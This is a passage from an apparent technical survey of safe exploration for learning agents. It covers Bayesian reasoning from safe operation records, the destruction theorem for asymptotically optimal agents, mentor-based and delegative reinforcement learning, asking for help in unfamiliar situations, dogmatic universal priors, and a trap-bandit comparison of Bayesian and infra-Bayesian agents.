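At the start, the agent's lifetime risk was 1 per cent, made up of a 0.63 per cent chance of dying within the first 100 uses and a 0.37 per cent chance of dying later. Surviving the first 100 uses did not remove nearly two-thirds of that lifetime risk, because the agent had to run the 0.63 per cent risk to learn that it would survive them. The green lights in the earlier example are much more valuable, because the agent sees them without taking the gamble. Premise 2 requires evidence that is harmless to collect in this way.

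A safe record is also weakest as evidence against dangers that rarely cause harm. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that the more often a supposed fault would cause failure, the sooner safe operation refutes it. If every use would be fatal in the dangerous world, one safe use rules that world out. But if only one use in 10,000 would be fatal, 100 safe uses lower its weight only from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

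When nobody knows how deadly the dangerous world would be, one can look for the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo show that, for a fixed probability that the system has no fault, the chance of surviving a given future period is lowest at a single intermediate failure rate. For the agent with 0.99 on "harmless" and 100 safe uses behind it, their formula gives a worst-case risk of about 0.25 per cent over the next 100 uses, which occurs if the danger kills about once in 145 uses. Over the next 10,000 uses, the worst-case risk is about 0.95 per cent. As the period gets longer, it approaches 1 per cent, the same limit as without the safe record.

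However long the operation lasts, the chance of survival is at least the probability that there is no danger at all. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that must handle 10,000 uses. To be 90 per cent sure of no accident based on a failure rate alone, an assessor would have to show that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 uses. A 90 per cent probability that the system has no dangerous fault gives at least the same assurance.

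A safe record supports predictions only about a comparable stretch of future use, so some engineers don't try to predict a system's whole lifetime in advance. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) contrasts the 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 series had made with the thousand or so test flights that might precede certification. It argues that certification needs only enough confidence to cover, say, the first six months, when few aircraft will be in service. Those six months then supply the evidence for the next six. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, develop this into a method for self-driving vehicles. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the probability of an accident exceeds an accepted level, and show how safe operation extends it. If people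 accepted a risk of 0.25 per cent, the agent's horizon after 100 safe uses would be about another 100 uses. Whether they should accept that risk is a separate question (see "What lifetime risk would be acceptable, and could it be shown?").

The horizon is measured in total use, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner, as does an agent that runs in many copies. If a thousand copies each draw their own hypothesis, they accumulate as much risk in one epoch as a single copy would in a thousand.

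I see three difficulties in carrying this method over to a learning agent. The first is that the calculations above treat each safe use as an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests. If the agent's 100 uses took place in similar conditions and provided only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the weight of the dangerous world would fall only to about 0.9 per cent, instead of 0.37 per cent.

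A learning agent also changes its behaviour. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that extends these methods to vehicles whose software has changed, by assuming that the change was an improvement. An agent that picks a new policy every epoch would need such an assumption every time, and the assumption fails when the new policy is the risky one. Finally, no record of safe operation exists before the first stage, so the safety of the people exposed to that stage depends entirely on the prior.

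### Evidence that cannot discriminate between hypotheses

The agent learns nothing about the gamble from the results of the ordinary action, because both hypotheses in the running example give those results the same probability. The likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the two probabilities, is therefore 1. Evidence lowers the probability of a false hypothesis only when that hypothesis and the true one predict different observations from actions the agent actually takes.

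An online exchange in 2026 debated how often real dangers are like this. The essay that started it, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure based on the evidence. The risk of a huge asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it, but the essay argues that the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity is not. Another year without disaster is about as likely under a model that predicts eventual disaster as under one that doesn't, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1. The essay claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not eliminate the influence of the priors.

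A commenter replied by imagining a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They have no precedent, but they can use physics to work out what will happen. The commenter thinks AI is similar, because people who disagree about its dangers rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics, and the everyday world provides plenty of evidence about all three. On this view, an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could resolve the dispute using existing information.

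The essay's author answered that everyone agrees on how meteors work, but people disagree about how AI works. Successful models are also modular, so two of them can share every part that explains the record so far and differ only in the part about the catastrophe. In that case, no amount of that record can distinguish between them.

This answer is mathematically correct. One can take any model that fits the record and change only its prediction about the gamble to get another that fits, as in the running example. But it doesn't follow that most of an agent's mistaken beliefs are like this, since harmless evidence can reveal many dangerous errors. The false hypotheses that survive make the same predictions as the true one everywhere except at the gamble. Only the prior can keep their weight down, and a prior that favours short descriptions will do so if the exception takes many extra bits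 to describe.

If both sides are each partly right, the weight of the false hypothesis falls quickly at first and then stops at a floor. Suppose it halves every epoch from 0.001 until it reaches one in a million, then stays there. A posterior sampler's lifetime risk is then about 0.3 per cent after 1,000 epochs, which is close to the safe row of the table, so a test of that length would hardly distinguish the two cases. After a million epochs the risk is 63 per cent.

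The claim about a thousand safe years is too strong. If the chance of disaster under the dangerous model were 1 per cent a year, a thousand years of survival would cut that model's odds by a factor of about 23,000. The claim holds only for a model in which those years were never dangerous, for example because the danger begins with systems more capable than any yet built. Some people hold such models, so a narrower version of the essay's point is still correct.

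Another worry is that survival may be unreliable evidence when a catastrophe would leave nobody to record it. As Thomas discusses in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, we could never find, in the historical record, an event that had permanently wiped out life on Earth. The worry is weaker for a catastrophe that the agent's supervisors would survive, since they would see the failures as well as the successes.

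The essay also argues that people with different frameworks can draw opposite conclusions from the same observation. Suppose a new AI model finds many previously unknown security flaws. Someone who expects AI to escape control may raise their estimate of the risk, because capabilities seem to be growing faster than safeguards. Someone who expects institutions to adapt may lower theirs, because they think the discovery will lead to regulation. A single Bayesian agent can update without this conflict, since each of its hypotheses assigns the observation a definite probability. But its supervisors may have a different prior, so the agent could become more confident because of evidence that alarms them.

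The essay's remedy is to look for precursors, observable events that would have to come before the catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. The rival camps would have to agree in advance that the event is a precursor and whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates. For a learning agent, the equivalent is a harmless trial whose result is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Ten independent trials that each halve the odds of a false hypothesis would reduce its probability from 0.001 to about one in a million before the agent had access to the gamble. But the agent, or someone else, has to know beforehand that the trials are harmless.

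## Exploring a world with traps, alone or with a mentor

An agent that starts out knowing little about its world often can't tell which untested actions are harmless. It can try one and risk a trap, or avoid it and perhaps miss something valuable forever.

An agent guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible must explore a certain amount, and in a dangerous world that amount is fatal. More recent designs offer a weaker guarantee and let a mentor do the exploring, or have the agent hold back when a situation looks unfamiliar.

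### How much exploring a guarantee requires

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best value available from its current position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced a strong and a weak version of this property. The strong version requires the gap between the two values to shrink to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires this only of the gap's running average, so the agent may keep making bad choices as long as they become rare. Both versions must hold in every environment of a given class, often all the computable ones.

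Cohen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with two actions, one that gives a reward with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. Suppose an agent takes the better action except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it takes the worse one. The worse action becomes increasingly rare, with only 20 uses in the first million steps, so the agent is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because its value drops by the same amount before each use of the worse action.

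*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that even the weak version requires the agent to explore infinitely often, in longer and longer unbroken bursts whose length depends on how it discounts the future. The strong version essentially requires exploration to end, and the same paper proves that no policy can satisfy it under any computable discount function. Leike and colleagues point out that this result applies only to deterministic policies. A later agent called Inq avoids the impossibility result by exploring at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn and falls to zero over time.

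Simple schedules for random exploration don't work in such a broad class. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and it can learn some important fact only by exploring at a step that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8, …). Over the agent's infinite lifetime, the expected number of explorations at those steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

Posterior sampling does much better. Leike and colleagues prove that its expected gap shrinks to zero in any countable class of environments that includes the true one, without assuming that mistakes are recoverable. The weight of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns more each time about what the best policy does. A hypothesis that wrongly predicts something better can last only until the agent draws it and tests the prediction. The theorem gives no rate, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates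 are probably impossible for classes this large.

In the running example, an agent has to take the gamble to test the promise. The posterior sampler eventually does so and ends up in the trap, where its value is 0. The theorem still holds, because 0 is also the best value available there.

### The destruction theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to every asymptotically optimal agent if no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. They call this the No Heaven Assumption. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as those rewards don't repeatedly fill so much of its effective horizon that its value gets ever closer to 1. The running example meets this condition whenever r is below 1. The proof also requires the agent's guarantee to cover all computable environments, with no restarts.

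The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent tries everything, and then that one of the things it tries destroys it.

1. Take any computable plan, such as opening a certain valve, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out the plan in that situation only three times, ever.
2. Now imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent carries out the plan a fourth time, and then pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable too, so the agent's guarantee must hold there as well.
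3. Because the agent never makes a fourth attempt, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, a value of 1 is one step away each time the situation recurs. By the No Heaven Assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap therefore never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
5. So the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, the probability of surviving k attempts is at most 0.99ᵏ, which goes to zero.

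For plans that take several steps, Cohen and colleagues extend the argument by induction.

The second environment resembles the false hypothesis in the running example. It fits everything the agent has seen, and in it one more try leads to heaven. The proof doesn't depend on this environment's weight, because a guarantee for every computable environment has to cover even the least probable ones. However many attempts fail, there is always another environment in which the next one succeeds.

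With probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it, meaning that, after some point, no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would have at least some fixed chance of destroying it. The word would be strange for a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway. But an agent that acts in the physical world and can find no way to come to harm must have lost most of its ability to affect anything.

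Weakly optimal agents do only slightly better. Either such an agent is destroyed, or its destruction stops being regularly accessible, meaning accessible in a positive fraction of all steps. The agent could survive a danger that arises more and more rarely.

Designers might try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by providing a heaven, which means giving the agent near-maximal reward forever once it recognises that they have decided to do so. The agent could then stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues point out that stopping would basically freeze its policy. They add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known when they wrote explore enough for the theorem to apply whether or not a heaven exists.

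The theorem does not establish when destruction happens, so for a particular agent in a particular world, the risk over the first million steps could be large or negligible.

A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's forum post about the result, objected that the class of all computable environments includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, the commenter argued, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that we are only "pretty sure" about physics, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A smaller class gives the agent less to try, but doesn't remove the problem by itself, since posterior sampling can end up in the trap with only two hypotheses.

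### Where ergodicity hides the problem

If the agent can get from any state to any other, the first half of the proof still applies, so the agent tries every plan infinitely often. But no plan can do permanent damage, so this exploration lets the agent learn thoroughly. Leike and colleagues show that, under a similar recoverability assumption and minor conditions on discounting, the regret of posterior sampling grows more slowly than time.

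Simplifying assumptions often do little harm in practice. For example, an algorithm built for noise that follows a bell curve usually performs only a little worse on real noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that the assumption of ergodicity is different, because an algorithm that relies on it does not account for catastrophic failure and so may fail catastrophically in a real environment.

The assumption can also be built into how researchers measure success. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of regret that compares the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent that has fallen into a trap then has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Asymptotic optimality has the same flaw. To count the loss, we have to compare the agent with a policy that started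 in the same place and avoided the trap.

### Priors that an agent can and cannot learn

One answer to the theorem is to give up asymptotic optimality and use an expected-value agent, which explores only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent deciding to stop. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else pays 0 forever. The agent gives a weight of 1/2 to "forever" and 1/4 to the possibility that the second action pays from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once and then returning to the first action if it fails is worth

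0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 from never trying. Suppose the agent tries the second action again at step 100 and gets nothing. The weight on "forever" is now 102/103, and one more try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up. If the second action starts to pay at step 200, the agent will never know. It is not asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

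A reader of the forum post asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayesian optimality. Cohen replied that how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior as broad as AIXI's. Such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures that it finds the right balance. We therefore learn little about an agent's safety from knowing that it is Bayes-optimal unless we also know its prior.

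Some priors leave the agent no good way to learn. Leike and colleagues call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees regret that grows more slowly than time. Kosoy's twin environments, each with a different fatal action, are not learnable. An agent that gives each twin a weight of one half has a Bayes-optimal policy, but whichever action it takes first, it has a one-half chance of losing everything.

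The running example is not learnable either, though the loss can be small. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.6, an agent that never gambles has an expected regret of 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.004 per step, and this never shrinks. That regret may be well worth accepting to stay out of the trap.

Other priors contain traps and are still learnable, because the agent can explore in stages. For example, an agent might control the pressure in a tank and get more reward at higher pressures. The tank bursts at some unknown pressure between 10 and 100 units, which is a trap, but under every hypothesis a warning light comes on one unit below that pressure. The agent can raise the pressure one unit at a time and stop when the light comes on, which means at most about a hundred steps of reduced reward. A posterior sampler might instead draw a hypothesis with a limit of 80, go straight to 79, and burst a tank whose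 real limit was 50.

Safety in this example depends on the warning light coming on before the tank bursts under every hypothesis. If we add a hypothesis under which the tank bursts without warning, no procedure for raising the pressure is safe under all of them, and the decision again depends on how much weight the agent gives that hypothesis.

A Bayes-optimal agent can work out a staged plan for itself because it takes the value of information into account. But computing such a plan exactly is impractical for all but small or specially structured problems. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a plan for just 20 steps has to cover 4²⁰ histories, more than a trillion. A practical agent would have to approximate the plan.

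### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen writes in the forum post that exploration isn't safe and that an agent should leave it to a person or another trusted entity. One commenter compared the agent to toddlers, who explore electrical sockets and moving vehicles if nobody stops them but grow into capable adults if protected.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that is uncertain about both its environment and its mentor's policy. It defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a limited amount, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert. In a simple simulated environment with traps, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

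This guarantee also concerns the value from wherever the agent is. Plaut and colleagues (2025) point out that such results define regret relative to the agent's earlier errors. When Mentee isn't deferring, it maximises expected value, so it could still take the gamble if its ordinary reward fell below ε. Pessimistic agents, some of which also use mentors, change this part of the design (see "Agents that plan for the worst plausible world").

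A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes least with a successful agent. But a mentor may avoid some fatal sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent proposes it. Letting the mentor choose the action protects against this, since the mentor would never have thought of the sequence.

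### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* bounds the full regret, including the loss from traps. The agent has a finite number N of hypotheses about a world with finitely many states and actions. Each hypothesis describes how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to the mentor. If it delegates, the mentor's action affects the world as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees the action and the result.

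The algorithm is a cautious form of posterior sampling:

1. At the start of each epoch, the agent draws a hypothesis and adopts the best policy under it.
2. Before each action, it asks of every remaining hypothesis whether the mentor might take this action in this state. If the answer is "never" under even one of them, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its weights on what it observes, and discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold.

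If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the epoch it takes only actions that pass the test in step 2, and it delegates when no action passes.

In every state, the mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and it must take a best long-term action with at least some fixed probability. The first condition makes the test work, because any action the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis is then safe under all of them. That includes the true hypothesis, unless the agent has wrongly discarded it.

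The second condition makes delegation informative. Suppose that, in the running example, the mentor takes a best action at least 5 per cent of the time. The agent draws the false hypothesis, under which the gamble is best, and would gamble if it acted on its own. It delegates instead, because the mentor never gambles under the true hypothesis. The mentor then takes the ordinary action. This has probability 1 under the true hypothesis but at most 0.95 under the false one, since the mentor would then gamble at least 5 per cent of the time. About 45 such observations reduce the weight of the false hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.001. The agent collects evidence about the gamble without taking it, which it could never do alone.

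The agent can also discover a good gamble through the same procedure. If the promise of heaven is true, the mentor will probably gamble before long, and the agent will see the result. The agent can then do much better than its mentor, who may take the best action only one time in twenty.

Kosoy's bounds depend on how far ahead the agent looks, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps for a discount factor γ. As this horizon grows, total regret grows no faster than the horizon's three-quarter power, and the number of delegations grows roughly as its fourth root. Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of 100 million steps would delegate about 100 times and lose about 1 per cent of the available reward. A bound on regret also limits the chance of an early trap. If the best policy is worth 0.6 and the expected loss is at most 0.01, the agent has at most a 1.7 per cent chance of losing everything at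 the start.

The constants in the bound can be large, though. One grows as N to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. Even if all the others were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing until the horizon exceeded 10¹² steps. The algorithm may do far better than this worst case in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. The designers must also fix the discount factor in advance, because the epoch length and the threshold depend on it.

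### Mentors who make mistakes

Human mentors sometimes take fatal actions by accident, which causes trouble for Kosoy's algorithm. Suppose every hypothesis allows for slips by giving the mentor at least a one-in-a-million chance of taking any action. Every action then passes the test of whether the mentor might take it, so the agent never delegates and the algorithm reduces to ordinary posterior sampling. An obvious fix is to let an action pass only if the mentor would take it with a probability of at least, say, 1 per cent. However, Kosoy's proof assumes a mentor who never enters a trap, so it doesn't cover mentors who make fatal mistakes.

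Even with that repair, the mentor can still slip. If a surgeon makes a fatal slip in one of every 10,000 decisions on average, the chance of at least one over 10,000 decisions is 63 per cent. If an agent delegates only 100 of those decisions to the surgeon and makes the other 9,900 without error, the risk from the surgeon's slips falls to about 1 per cent. Delegating less therefore reduces the risk from random slips, but not from mistaken beliefs. A surgeon who wrongly thinks that a procedure is safe will choose it every time, and the agent will learn to do the same.

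In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) account for imperfect mentors by defining the agent's regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's. If the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent that does so too has almost no regret. They therefore argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

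### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also avoid using a Bayesian posterior because computing one is often intractable. Their agent's only feedback is what the mentor would do, which it learns by asking. It never observes how risky an action was.

To apply this to situations it hasn't asked about, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If x and x′ are two situations, then using in x the action that the mentor would take in x′ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most

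L × (the distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. With L = 0.1, copying the mentor's choice from a situation 0.01 away adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The 2025 paper gives the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and the other with a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If doctors treat 3 mm as a sharp cut-off, a suitable measure of distance would have to place the two cases far apart.

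This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of steps, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so asking for help in one section reveals nothing about the others.

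Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps. It knows the correct action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe through all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result applies when the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm. The agent uses such an algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It follows the prediction if it has seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The algorithm limits how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity check limits how much harm each error can do. The agent's total extra risk of catastrophe and the fraction of steps in which it asks both go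 to zero as the planned period of operation gets longer.

In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that also have to earn reward in a world with traps, infinitely many states and no restarts. They define the agent's regret as how much less reward it earns than a mentor who starts in the same state and follows its own path. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap, every step the agent spends there adds to its regret. They prove that, over T steps, this regret is at most about T + 1 times the bound on the extra risk of catastrophe. An agent that keeps the extra risk low enough in every world covered by the assumptions therefore earns nearly as much as its mentor.

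If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, both the regret and the number of requests for help grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a request, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

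Describing a hospital patient or a road scene would take far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and building a reliable one is a major open problem. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests.

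Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor, but it needs a finite list of hypotheses and states. The agent of Plaut and colleagues can handle situations that never repeat exactly, but it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor.

### Paying for checks, or abstaining

An earlier model from online forums, known as bandits with catastrophes, uses a more limited kind of help. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. In this version, the learner can have an action checked before taking it, but each check counts as a loss. The size of that loss determines how much risk the learner accepts. If a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 and a check is a loss of 1, a learner that minimises expected loss requests a reliable check only when it thinks the probability of catastrophe is above 0.001. Risks just below that level can still add up over many actions.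 A check also requires someone who can recognise a dangerous action, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a mentor will always be able to.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) note that it may be impractical to give every deployed AI system a human supervisor. Their agent has no supervisor, but it has an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step it can run this policy or abstain. Abstaining earns 0 and teaches it nothing. Running the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. As in the work with mentors, the agent assumes that similar situations have similar results, so the policy's reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. The reward is positive at one fully familiar point.

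If every situation is far from the familiar point, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time. In Liaw and Plaut's proof, an agent that will run for T steps meets only situations at distance T. Each time the agent runs the policy, it earns 1 in one world and 1 − LT in the other. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, an agent that always abstains misses a total of 1,000 in the good world, while an agent that runs the policy even once in the bad world loses 999. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in until it runs the policy. An agent with a prior could still choose the option with the higher expected reward, but it could not guarantee a good result in both worlds.

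If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the agent can do better. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar point at a distance of ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of steps, and abstains from everything beyond it. It divides the area inside into small cells and runs the policy in each cell until the results show that it does harm there. For a million steps, the boundary is at a distance of about 14, so a single mistake does at most a little over 14 × L of harm. Like the tank's warning light, the boundary lets the agent learn from errors that it can tolerate.

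The boundary moves outwards as the planned period grows, so an agent built to run for longer accepts larger single losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough period can make up for any of them. The trap in the running example is different because the loss it causes grows with the period.

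## When the prior or the set of hypotheses is wrong

Most of the guarantees so far, including those for posterior sampling and for Kosoy's delegating agent, assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Several of the risk estimates also assume that the agent's weights are accurate. The third premise for trust is that the prior and the set of hypotheses are sound, and it can fail in three ways. The agent may have the right hypotheses but weight them badly, its set may leave out the true world, or it may compute its posterior inexactly.

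### What a sound prior guarantees

A prior is sound if its weights match how often each kind of world occurs. Suppose 10,000 factories each install an agent that faces the gamble, and the gamble succeeds in 100 of them. An agent with ε = 0.01 has a sound prior. If all the agents use posterior sampling, about 100 of them gamble in the first epoch, and about 99 of those end up in the trap. Each agent could have calculated this risk in advance as 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The estimate is slightly too low for factories where the gamble leads to the trap and too high for those where it succeeds, but it is right on average. Later estimates are also right on average, because among agents that have seen the same history, the share for which a hypothesis is true matches its posterior weight.

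A sound prior also limits how often posterior sampling makes mistakes. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke, 2026) shows that in bandit problems where each action's payoffs are drawn independently from the agent's prior, posterior sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average, as any other policy. But the paper counts any choice other than the best action as a mistake, so a ruinous choice counts the same as one that is only slightly worse than the best.

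An agent's confidence in its own probabilities does not show that its prior is sound. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* proves that any coherent Bayesian, even one with a terrible prior, expects to be well calibrated, meaning that of the events it considers 30 per cent likely, about 30 per cent will happen in the long run. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) adds that every such forecaster fails on typical sequences of events, where "typical" is meant in a topological sense that ignores how probable the forecaster thinks the sequences are. For example, no forecaster can be calibrated in a world where it snows exactly on the days when the forecaster gives snow a probability below one half.

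The guarantee also holds only on average over possible worlds, and the agent acts in just one. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that if the truth is a single fixed world, no prior that spreads its weight over several worlds can guarantee this kind of validity. With 10,000 factories, we could count how often the gamble succeeds. If an agent acts only once, on a whole economy, we can't measure such a frequency, and "sound" can only mean that the weights reflect the available evidence well.

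### A universal prior can make an agent dogmatic

A prior can be bad even if it gives positive weight to every computable environment. Priors that do this are called universal, and AIXI uses one. There are infinitely many universal priors, and Leike and Hutter show that some make AIXI behave absurdly. For any computable policy, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI sticks to that policy unless its prospects become very poor. They call this a dogmatic prior.

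The construction starts with a universal prior and adds one environment. This environment behaves as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The new environment gets weight 1/(1 + δ), for some small δ, and the original hypotheses share the remaining δ/(1 + δ). Departing from the policy is then worth at most δ/(1 + δ), while following it is worth the same as before. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as its value under the original prior is more than δ. As in the running example, nothing the agent observes while following the policy changes these weights.

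The chosen policy could even be the gamble. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.6, the gamble is worth 0.01 under the original prior and the ordinary action is worth 0.6. If δ = 0.005, the gamble is still worth 0.01, but the value of the ordinary action falls to about 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003. The agent therefore gambles immediately, even though the true world has a positive weight and a single ordinary reward would have refuted the dogma.

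Leike and Hutter also give a less dramatic example, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them. Pure prediction, where guesses have no effect on what the predictor sees, does not have this problem, because the predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Switching from one universal prior to another changes a predictor's total number of errors on a computable sequence only by a constant.

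A designer is unlikely to choose such a prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter call their examples unnatural, but a formal rule that excludes them is hard to find. A universal prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of a hypothesis, and with δ = 0.005, the dogmatic language makes the original programs only about 8 bits longer. We could require the language to be simple relative to some reference language, but we would then have to choose that reference. The same reweighting works for Bayesian agents in general, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not contain the agent's own weighted average. The theorem shows that giving every possibility some weight is not enough to make an agent behave sensibly, though it does not show that realistic priors are dogmatic.

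### The trap bandit

A much simpler error in the prior can cause disaster. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a bandit problem with two actions, called arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm with the higher probability of reward is a trap arm, which has a small chance on each pull of losing the agent 1,000.

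The two Bayesian agents start with some probability that the world is risky. One is greedy and always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward, and the other uses posterior sampling. A third agent, which is infra-Bayesian, has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward but none for whether the world is risky. It judges each arm by the lower of the arm's values in the safe and risky worlds. Regret is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

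| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
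| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regrets imply that each run had 100 pulls and that the trap arm had a 1 per cent chance of disaster per pull. In a safe world, pulling the worse arm loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so 100 pulls give the regret of 40 in the table. In a risky world, the trap arm is worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull. That is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3, so 100 pulls give a regret of 960.

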